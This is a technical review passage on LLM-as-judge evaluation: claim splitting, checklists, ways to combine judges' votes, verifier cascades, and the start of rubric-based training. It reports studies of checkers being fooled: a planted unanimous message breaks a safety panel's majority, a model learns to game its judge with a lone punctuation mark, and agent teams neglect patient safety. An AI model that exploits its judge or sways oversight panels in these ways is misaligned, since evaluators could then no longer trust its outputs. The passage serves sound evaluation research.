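Early claim-by-claim methods checked the claims made in the text itself. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a long text into atomic facts and checks each against a knowledge source. An atomic fact is a short statement that contains one piece of information. SAFE (2024) checks the facts with web searches. Both methods mostly measure *factual precision*, the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports. Precision doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography that makes only one claim gets a perfect score if that claim is true.

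CheckEval (2024) broke qualities such as fluency into yes/no questions by hand and used the share of questions answered "yes" as the score. TICK (2024) has a language model write a new checklist for each request. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) rebuilt both methods in one software library and tested the TICK version on 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be preferred. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15.

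Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), with a separate list for each of its 5,000 health conversations.

### Splitting the answer, the reference, both or neither

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether it matters which text the judge splits. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four prompts:

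- Split the candidate into claims and look for each one in the reference.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Do both.
- Judge the whole candidate against a short rubric, without splitting anything.

Each prompt used a single call to the model. Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and made two candidate answers per question. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts.

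| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (holistic) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Splitting the candidate scored 7 to 16 points below holistic judging, including with a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Splitting the reference scored 12 to 21 points above it and used 28–29% more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. Half the candidates were exact copies of the reference, so a judge that labelled everything "supported" would have scored 50%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite did little better when they split the candidate, labelling only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers as incomplete.

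One of the questions, which asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge, shows why. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, while the candidate gives only the first date. The candidate therefore contains one claim, which the reference supports, and checking that claim doesn't reveal the missing second date. Splitting the reference instead produces two claims, only one of which the candidate covers. Opus 4.6 judged the candidate "supported" when it split the candidate and "partially supported" when it split the reference.

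Zhang's main prompt for splitting the candidate didn't mention completeness, whereas the holistic rubric did. This difference doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Zhang added completeness to the prompt in a smaller test with 50 candidates, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

Splitting both the answer and the reference into claims worked worse than splitting the reference alone, although the judge had to produce the same list of missing claims. This may be partly because all four prompts put the verdict before any lists, so a judge that followed this order chose its verdict before writing down any claims. The results therefore show the effect of telling a judge what to compare. A judge that wrote its list first might do better under any of the three splitting prompts.

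On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists of names, whole-answer judging was right more than 99% of the time. Splitting the reference into claims matched that accuracy but used 63–69% more tokens. Omissions are probably easy to notice when the judge can compare two lists.

The order reversed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates were popular misconceptions: splitting the candidate beat holistic judging by 0.5 to 3.3 points, but the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four judges. According to one candidate, you have to drive on the right side of the road, while according to the reference, it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 rejected the claim when it split the candidate, but called it partially supported when it judged the whole. Checking each claim may help a judge detect contradictions. Splitting the reference did about as well here, so these results don't show that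 splitting the candidate is the best way to find false claims.

### What counts as the right verdict

Zhang derived the correct verdicts from the datasets instead of asking people to judge the answers. Each incomplete ASQA candidate contained the first half of the official sub-answers, so the ASQA test rewards strictness about completeness. Splitting the reference answer into parts nearly reverses the steps that created the test.

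As another standard, Zhang personally labelled 60 of the candidates for factual correctness and disagreed with the constructed label on nine, all from ASQA. For a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, the candidate gave the right date but left out when Congress passed the amendment, which the reference included. Zhang considered the answer fully supported.

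Changing nine labels reversed the order of the methods. With the new labels, splitting the candidate was right on 54 of the 60 for Opus 4.6, holistic judging on 52, and splitting the reference, previously the best method, on 50. The differences are small, and the labels are one person's opinion.

Another test used full answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote to 50 ASQA questions. When the judges split the reference, they accepted only 16% to 38% of these answers, depending on the judge and the model that wrote them. Some of the answers were incomplete, so we can't tell how many rejections were mistakes. A designer whose reference contains more than the user asked for can expect many such rejections.

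The main tests also never included a candidate that covered the whole reference and then added something false. Like the five checks about the shoes, splitting the reference has no step for catching such an addition, so its high scores come from a test that left out its main weakness. If both omissions and false additions matter, a designer could split each text in a separate call, which Zhang didn't try.

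### Checklists can make judges agree without making them right

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, reports one of the largest gains in agreement between judges from using a checklist. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions. When different judges rated answers on a few abstract qualities, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35. Jeong then had a model write five to eight criteria for each question and gave every judge the same fixed list, and the correlation rose to 0.82.

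Each criterion had to name something the judge could find in the answer, such as a particular protein change identified as a possible mechanism. A criterion like "discusses the mechanism well" was not acceptable. For a question about whether treatments targeting the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease, one criterion required the answer to acknowledge that no such treatment had entered clinical trials for the disease. Judges could mark a criterion as met, partly met or not met, so these were not strictly yes/no checks.

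Both correlations measure agreement between AI judges, and Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with experts' judgements. Judges who use the same frozen checklist can agree because they all follow the same mistake in it. If the checklist for the shoe shop gave the return period as 14 days, competent judges would all reject a reply that correctly said 30. Jeong's checklist writer also saw model-written reference answers, and about 74% of the citations in those answers pointed to papers that didn't support the claim. Jeong didn't use these citations as a standard for grading, but other mistakes in the reference answers could have ended up in the checklists.

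In a separate part of the study, two AI judges agreed more with each other than with a person. They assessed whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, and Cohen's kappa between their verdicts was 0.755. When a person without medical expertise checked a sample, kappa with the two judges was only 0.29 and 0.51. The person may have been wrong, but we can't tell from the judges' agreement with each other.

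In *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), three judge models from different companies scored 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each reply a single score from 1 to 10, the two that differed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same position in their rankings. When the judges instead answered a yes/no question about each criterion, that number rose to 14. It reached all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria.

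The judges' agreement on how the models rank overstates their agreement on individual verdicts, because a model's rank depends on thousands of verdicts and many disagreements cancel out. The judges were unanimous on 84% of individual verdicts. Removing criteria also made agreement more likely, since one filter dropped those that the two best models failed and the worst one passed.

The checklist may also have been biased. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after reading three sample replies, including one of its own, and then came first in the ranking. With single scores, the judge from Google had ranked a Google model first. The researchers didn't compare the rankings with human ratings, so we don't know which order people would prefer.

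### Comparisons with human ratings

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared whole-answer and claim-by-claim judging in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* and found no consistent advantage for splitting. In one test, three experts had judged how well 250 model outputs followed instructions, giving each output an overall rating from 1 to 5 and answering yes/no questions about its parts. The table shows how well each type of AI verdict agreed with the experts' verdicts of the same type, measured by Kendall's tau with an adjustment for ties.

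| What the judge was asked | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes/no questions, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Yes/no questions, each in its own call | 0.464 | 0.445 |

The overall rating did better, but the measure may favour it. Huynh and colleagues' description suggests that they compared individual yes/no answers. If so, even a perfect judge couldn't have scored above about 0.71, which is lower than the maximum for a five-point rating. This is because the experts' answers had only two values, while the judge's scores were based on probabilities and would rarely tie.

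The two yes/no rows are easier to compare because both use the same questions. When the judge answered all the questions in one call, its answers skewed heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect a form of confirmation bias, in which an early impression of the text carries over to later answers. Separate calls avoid this, but the judge then has to reread the text for every question.

The results for student essays varied with the complexity of the overall rubric. On one task, where that rubric was long and had many interacting requirements, GPT-4o's scores matched people's better on four of the five separate qualities than on the overall score. On two tasks with simpler rubrics, its scores matched people's better on the overall score than on most of the separate qualities. Splitting a judgment into parts may help mainly when the judge would otherwise have to weigh too much at once.

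Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether a judge needs a checklist every time. They had each of eight models judge every item ten times without a checklist, and added one only if the ten verdicts varied enough. They tried six ways of writing the checklists, giving 48 combinations of model and method. Using checklists selectively led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations when the models chose the better of two answers, but made no significant difference in any when they rated single answers from 1 to 5.

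When comparing two answers, six of the eight models still did worst with no checklist. The evidence against checklists comes mainly from the ratings, where the human standard was weak. The experts' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier half of the items and 0.52 on the harder half, so a better judge might not have agreed with them more closely.

The researchers also removed checks one at a time to see which ones lowered agreement with people. In checklists that had reduced agreement, about 40% of the checks were harmful in this way, though most had only a small effect. The researchers read a sample of the harmful checks and considered more than 85% of them reasonable. Many also matched criteria that people had written for the same task. Human raters may not apply their own written criteria consistently when they give an overall score, so a check that lowers correlation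 with that score isn't necessarily wrong.

### Combining the verdicts

A checklist produces several verdicts, so a designer who needs one decision must choose how to combine them. Zhou and Tan give the two most common formulas. The *pass rate* is the number of "yes" verdicts divided by the number of checks. The *weighted score* gives important checks more weight, as the training rewards described earlier do.

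A weighted score allows good points to make up for a serious error. Jeong's checklist on Alzheimer's disease has seven criteria with a total weight of 18, and an answer counts as solving the question if it scores at least 0.5. An answer could name the right mechanism and treatments and cite real studies, but claim that the treatments are proven to work in people. It would fail the criterion against that claim and the two that require caution, and each of the three has a weight of 3. It would still score 9 out of 18, or 0.5, and count as solving the question.

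Requiring every check to pass prevents this, but it also rejects many good answers. Suppose a checklist has ten checks, and the judge passes a good answer on each check 95% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a good answer has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing all ten, so the rule rejects about 40% of good answers.

Another option is to make one check critical, so an answer must pass it but may fail one of the others. The table compares the rules, assuming each check wrongly passes 10% of the answers that have the fault it tests for.

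| Rule | Good answers that pass | Answers with a critical fault that pass | Answers with one minor fault that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten checks | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| Any nine of the ten | 91% | 66% | 66% |
| The critical check and at least eight others | 88% | 9% | 66% |

The third rule works well if minor faults are tolerable. In the shoe shop, the postage check might be critical because a false promise costs the shop money, while leaving out "unworn" might not matter much.

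The 60% figure assumes that the judge's mistakes on different checks are independent. If the mistakes all fell on the same answers, 95% of good answers would pass all ten checks. If the judge never made more than one mistake on the same answer, only 50% would. Designers can find the real figure by running the whole checklist on answers they know to be good. Asking several judges about each check would also change these rates.

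### Measuring each check's errors

An average error rate can hide a few bad checks. To find them, a designer needs answers for which the right verdict on every check is known. The designer can then count false accepts and false rejects for each check.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how to get the right verdicts without human labels. Zhu wrote ten statements for each of 15 science questions and built 210 short answers, each from a random selection of the statements. When a statement was left out, Zhu put a misleading sentence on the same topic in its place about two-thirds of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each of the ten statements. Its verdicts were usable for 180 of the answers.

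The judge got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, almost always by marking a missing statement as present. It made this error on 10.4% of the missing statements and the opposite error on only 0.1% of those that were present. A designer could safely require an answer to pass all ten of this judge's checks. If its false rejects were independent, about 99% of complete answers would pass, and so would about 10% of answers with one statement missing.

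The errors were also concentrated. Of the 130 checks, 96 had no errors, and the worst five accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. One answer about refrigerators said that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentioned a valve. The judge still marked it as saying that the liquid passes through an expansion valve, which lowers its pressure, possibly because that statement is true. The check also combines two claims, and asking only whether the answer mentions an expansion valve might work better.

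A check's position in the list may also affect the judge's accuracy. The judge was wrong on 14.4% of the checks that came first, about three times its average error rate. Shuffling the order would show whether the position or the content of those checks caused the errors.

The error rate of the final decision depends on the pass mark as well as on the error rate of single verdicts. When an answer needed four statements to pass, the judge's decision was right 96.1% of the time, but this fell to 90.0% when it needed six. The average answer contained between five and six statements, so many fell just below the higher mark, where one false accept was enough to pass them. With a pass mark of five, the decision was right for 92.8% of the 180 usable replies, but counting the 30 unusable replies as wrong decisions lowers this to 79.5%.

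Zhu's artificial answers repeat the statements word for word, so real answers would probably be harder to judge. Each check had only 12 to 14 answers, too few to measure its error rates well. If a judge accepts five of seven answers that should fail, the true false-accept rate could be from 29% to 96%. Even with no false accepts in 30 such answers, the true rate could be about 10%. If real answers seldom fail a check, a designer can create more failures by deleting or changing the relevant fact.

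A designer can find some bad checks without known verdicts. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed checks that every model passed or every model failed, as well as checks whose verdicts changed when the same judge repeated the test. These filters help rank models, but a check that every current model passes may still be worth keeping if it guards against a serious fault. A judge can also repeat the same wrong verdict, so the remaining checks still need to be tested against known verdicts. After rewriting a check, a designer should test it on new answers.

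## Combining correlated yes/no verdicts

When several judges answer the same yes/no question, a designer has to combine their votes into one verdict. A simple majority counts every vote equally, regardless of how reliable each judge is or which judges tend to vote together.

### Weighted votes and Dawid-Skene estimation

A weighted vote gives reliable judges more influence. Suppose half of all answers are right and three judges make independent errors. Judge 1 is correct 90% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 are each correct 70% of the time. Judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. Judge 1's vote favours "no" by 9 to 1. Each yes vote favours "yes" by 7 to 3, and multiplying the two gives odds of about 5.4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 5.4 in favour of "no", so the answer is probably wrong (62%) even though the majority accepted it.

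A judge's yes can also deserve a different weight from its no. If a strict judge accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, its yes multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 12, while its no divides them by only about 2.4.

A designer with labelled answers can count these rates directly. Dawid and Skene's method estimates them from the votes alone:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth.
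2. Count how often each judge says yes to the answers guessed to be right, and to those guessed to be wrong.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The method assumes that the judges' verdicts are independent given the correct answer, so it counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy. If three of five judges are near-copies, their shared verdict becomes the first guess at the correct answer, and the method then rates those three as accurate and the two that disagree as inaccurate. This may be one reason it recovered so little of the lost accuracy for Kohli's nine judges.

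### Two yes votes that point to no

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add the dependence between judges to the calculation. Let *J*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* says yes and 0 if it says no. For answers whose true label is *y*, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp( Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ ).

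Each *h* describes one judge's tendency to say yes. Each *W* applies to a pair of judges, making them more likely to both say yes if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every *W* is zero, the judges are independent given the truth. Physicists developed this formula, the Ising model, to describe magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up.

The *h* values differ between right and wrong answers. If the *W* values are the same for both, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the *W* values also differ, the best rule also has to use pairs of votes, because whether two judges agree is evidence about the answer.

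Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with three judges, where judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the truth is "no" and disagree when it is "yes". This might happen if both judges usually accept or both reject a fluent wrong answer, but each finds different faults in right answers. The next table adds invented numbers to their example.

| Votes of judges 2 and 3 | Wrong answers | Right answers |
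|---|---|---|
| Both no | 65% | 5% |
| One yes, one no | 10% | 80% |
| Both yes | 25% | 15% |

Half of all answers are right. Judge 1 returns yes for 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are independent of those from judges 2 and 3. Taken separately, judges 2 and 3 each return yes for 55% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so both are somewhat informative.

If judge 1 says no and judges 2 and 3 say yes, a method that assumes independence gives this pattern a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063 for a wrong answer and 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.091 for a right one. The estimated chance that the answer is right is then 59%, which agrees with the majority vote. But judges 2 and 3 actually both say yes on 25% of wrong answers and only 15% of right ones. With these joint frequencies, the probabilities are 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 for a wrong answer and 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 for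 a right one, so the chance that the answer is right is only 20%.

The paper also gives a numerical example with the same three votes. Assuming independence puts the probability of "yes" at 96.8%, even with each judge's exact error rates, but the true probability is 3.8%. This example is less realistic because two of its judges say yes far more often when the truth is "no".

### Gains on three tasks, and what the model needs

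Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the methods with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was factually correct. The weighted vote in the table uses rates estimated without labels, as in Dawid and Skene's method.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Ising, same *W* for both labels | Ising, different *W* |
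|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Allowing for dependence between judges made the weighted vote 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate. The gain over the simple majority was larger on summaries, and most of it came from estimating each judge's error rates. About half the summaries were correct, so the simple majority did little better than guessing, possibly because the judges leaned too far towards one verdict. The table leaves out the best single judge, which is often hard for a panel to beat.

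These gains conflict with Kohli's expectation that modelling dependence would hardly help. The effective-votes formula treats correlation only as a loss of information, but correlation also provides information when it differs between right and wrong answers. In an extreme case that Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse, every judge says yes half the time whatever the truth, so a single vote gives no information. But the judges agree with each other much more strongly under one true label than the other, so with enough judges, the level of agreement reveals the truth.

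Fitting the model takes many votes because it has many unknowns. With ten judges, the version with different *W* values has 111: ten individual tendencies and 45 pair effects for each of the two labels, plus the overall share of right answers. Dawid and Skene's method has 21. For the results above, Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task, and every judge voted on each item. Like Dawid and Skene's, their procedure alternates between estimating the truth and refitting the model.

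Three judges can produce only eight patterns of votes, and only seven of the pattern frequencies are independent. The statistical model has 13 unknowns, so no number of unlabelled votes from three judges could determine them. By this count, a panel needs at least five judges or some labelled answers.

The estimates don't carry over from one task to another. The average *W* between models from different companies was 0.375 on relevance and 0.111 on summaries. Labels are still needed to check the result, because the model can't detect an error that all the judges share.

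### Panels that vote on each criterion

Many panels vote on each criterion of a rubric separately. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI agents look for flaws in real design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and judges check which expert criticisms each agent found. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge every criterion three times, and the median of the nine verdicts decides the result. Two people independently labelled a sample of 852 verdicts.

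| Compared with | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI judgement, on average | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| The majority of nine | 92.4% | 89.7% |

The two people agreed with each other on 89.6% of the criteria. A yes/no verdict can match only one of them when they disagree, so no panel could average more than 94.8% agreement with the two. The majority of nine judgements averaged 91.0%, compared with 89.9% for a single judgement, which closed about a quarter of the gap to that limit. The nine judgements were unanimous on 86% of all criteria, so the vote could only make a difference on the other 14%. A smaller panel might have done nearly as well, since repeated verdicts from one judge usually contain the same errors, as Yang and colleagues found.

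Voting criterion by criterion can also accept an answer that every judge would reject. Suppose an answer must meet three criteria, and each of three judges thinks it fails a different one. Every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the answer passes. This result is right if the three objections are mistakes, but wrong if each judge noticed a real fault that the others missed.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by Jev, a decision model. They also tested a cascade, in which Jev judges every criterion and passes the verdicts it is least sure of to a language model. With the cheaper language models, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the test items themselves. The cascade keeps Jev's confident verdicts, where the language models most often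 made the same mistakes.

In the main test, a cascade could match the best language model's accuracy at less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets of items.

### Majority, unanimity and veto

The number of yes votes an answer needs determines which errors the panel makes. Under *unanimity*, a single rejection blocks an answer. Under a *minority veto*, blocking an answer takes a set number of rejections, smaller than a majority. The next table assumes five judges that make errors independently, each accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

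| Rule | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Veto by any two | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Unanimity | 41.0% | 0.2% |

In this example, majority voting mainly reduces false rejects, while the veto mainly reduces false accepts. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false accepts but rejects two in five correct answers.

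If each judge misses most errors, a majority vote misses even more. Five independent judges that each accept 75% of wrong answers would accept 90% of them by majority vote. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found judges like this in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged whether each piece was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

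A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The improvement is modest because the judges shared many errors. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so even letting a single judge veto feedback would have missed it.

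Requiring unanimity for both yes and no verdicts also leaves more cases undecided. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, requiring two panels to be unanimous made predictions of A/B tests slightly more reliable, but only 21% of the tests received a prediction. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead checks a panel's acceptances against evidence when there is a high risk that the judges share an error.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

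A designer who only wants to know how often a generator is right can correct the judges' pass rate instead of improving their verdicts. In the notation used for verifier gain, where *a* is the generator's accuracy and *t* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, a judge's overall pass rate is

*P* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*, so *a* = (*P* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a judge accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and passes 94% of a generator's output, the generator's accuracy is (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. With such a lenient judge, the estimate is very sensitive to the pass rate. If the pass rate were 93%, the estimate would fall to 86%.

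Jain and colleagues made the estimate more stable by fitting all 14 judges and 14 generators together, which gave them 196 pass rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns. They anchored the result with expert labels, which were available for the feedback from six of the generators. The table shows the errors in the estimated share of valid feedback, in percentage points.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
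| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by four of 14, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Correction with five labelled generators | 1.2 |

Most of the majority rule's error came from badly formatted replies. About 10% of the verdicts were missing, and the majority rule effectively counted them as rejections. The veto rule counts only actual rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

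The veto's error was small because its mistakes nearly cancelled out in the pass rate, so it doesn't show that the individual verdicts were good. About 92.5% of the feedback was valid. At its average rates, the veto wrongly rejected valid feedback amounting to 4.2% of the total and wrongly accepted invalid feedback amounting to 5.2%. If a student saw only the accepted feedback, about one piece in 18 would still be invalid.

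The comparison between the last two rows also favours the correction, because the two errors are measured differently. The veto's 2.8 points is its largest error on any of the six generators. The correction's 1.2 points is an average of single errors, because calibrating on five generators left only one for testing each time. The "few" labelled sets were also large, with about 1,000 pieces of feedback each. But the correction needed only one such set to match the veto. The veto needs labels too, because Jain and colleagues used them to find that four was the best threshold.

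The correction assumes that each judge's error rates stay the same from one generator to the next. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that they don't, since judges accept more of a strong generator's mistakes. A designer can avoid this assumption by labelling a sample of answers from every new generator, but then the judge saves only some of the labelling. A standard method is to measure the judge's errors on the labelled sample and use them to adjust its pass rate on a much larger unlabelled one. Even with unlimited unlabelled answers, the fraction of labels this saves is at most the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

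That saving is about 7% for the lenient judge above paired with a generator that is right 90% of the time. It is 43% for a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, paired with a generator that is right 80% of the time. A designer who would otherwise label 1,000 answers would still need to label about 930 in the first case and 570 in the second.

### Checks in series

Some systems run checks, or gates, one after another and release an answer only if it passes them all. This is equivalent to requiring a unanimous yes, but it takes fewer checks because each gate runs only on answers that the earlier ones accepted. If each of three independent gates passes 20% of wrong answers, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of wrong answers pass all three.

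Now suppose that every gate accepts the same 10% of wrong answers. If each gate still passes 20% of wrong answers overall, it must pass one in nine of the rest. Three gates together then pass 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, of wrong answers.

| Gates | Wrong answers that pass, independent gates | Wrong answers that pass, 10% blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
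| No limit | 0% | 10% |

A test of one gate couldn't distinguish the two columns. Adding a second gate removes almost all the errors that any number of added gates could remove, so a third hardly helps.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives the general rule for the share of wrong answers that pass *k* gates. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a gate, and the share is the average of αᵏ across all wrong answers. The wrong answers left after several gates are those the verifier is most likely to pass, so each new gate catches a smaller share of them.

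Correlation matters even without perfect blind spots. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are right, a gate passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and any two gates' verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers released by five gates would be right, but with this correlation the figure is 95.3%.

Those calculations assume that gates never reject a right answer. If gates sometimes do reject right answers, adding more gates can make the released answers less accurate. In Han's example, a gate accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. By then, the remaining wrong answers are mostly ones that nearly always pass, while many right answers still have a fair chance of being rejected at every gate.

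A designer can estimate the correlation by running the same verifier twice on wrong answers from the actual generator. A verifier that passes 30% of them on each run would pass 9% both times if its verdicts were independent. If it instead passes 15.3% both times, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. True blind spots, meaning errors that always pass, are much harder to measure. In a simulation with five verdicts per answer, Han could barely distinguish them from errors that pass 97% of the time, although the blind spots limit accuracy to 91% and the other errors set no limit.

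Han tested the theory only on simulated data, and it uses a single correlation, which describes repeated or closely related verifiers better than a mixture of different ones. Still, the blind-spot calculation needs few assumptions, and it supports replacing a third similar gate with one that uses other evidence, such as a source or a test run.

### When checkers see one another's verdicts

All these calculations assume that the judges vote separately. If a judge reads the others' verdicts first, its vote may only repeat theirs. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six small open-weight models decide whether content was safe, then asked again after showing them a message from six supposed colleagues. When the colleagues abstained, the majority flagged 43% of harmless items as unsafe. When the colleagues all wrongly said "unsafe", the majority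 flagged every harmless item. The colleagues' verdicts were invented rather than taken from the panel, and real panels are rarely unanimous and wrong on every item, but the result shows that a message shown to every judge can completely remove the protection of a majority vote.

*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that letting judges debate amplified bias in every pairing of judge and critic it tested. Having another model read the separate verdicts and decide was about as consistent as using a single judge. It is therefore safest to record each verdict before any discussion, so that the designer can still count the original votes.

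Working together can also change what checkers look for. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents were Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a level that made this impossible, so they had to choose between the two aims.

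Teams generally chose programs that missed more cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any part of it.

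Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a problem for another to handle. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across the five models, single agents' catch rate was 24 percentage points higher than teams', but controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. This result may overstate how much the behaviours explain, because the model that labelled them had access to information about how each program had performed. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

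The same thing could happen in a panel of judges that read one another's verdicts, though the experiment didn't test this. A judge told that eight others will check the same answer may leave the difficult part to them. If all nine do this, together they would check the answer less thoroughly than one careful judge working alone.

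## A model trained to satisfy an AI checker

Training a model on a judge's verdicts changes the answers the judge has to mark. An ordinary test uses answers that weren't written to please the judge, but training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the judge rewards. If the judge wrongly accepts an odd kind of answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts, a test on 1,000 answers will probably miss the flaw. But each time training rewards that kind of answer, the model becomes more likely to produce it again, and it may end up producing little else. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises but the answers don't get better.

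In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Two related judges were 98% and 93% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but the more accurate one accepted a single punctuation mark as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, and the less accurate judge in only one of three.

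Which pattern a model exploits first depends on how often the model already produces it and how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. A pattern that it produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A pattern that it produces only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited always had the highest product of the two rates. In just six of those runs, it was also the pattern the judge accepted most often.

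The ground truth was reliable because a program compared each final answer with the official one. However, the researchers had planted the patterns in the model beforehand. Only 19 of its 174,760 original answers contained any of them, and without the planted patterns, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps.

### From yes/no verdicts to an update

On open-ended questions, the judge usually marks answers against a rubric. *Rubric-based reinforcement learning* repeats four steps:

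1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier marks each criterion in the question's rubric as met or not met.
3. A program turns the verdicts into the weighted score described earlier. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer earns its weight by avoiding the fault.
4. The training algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

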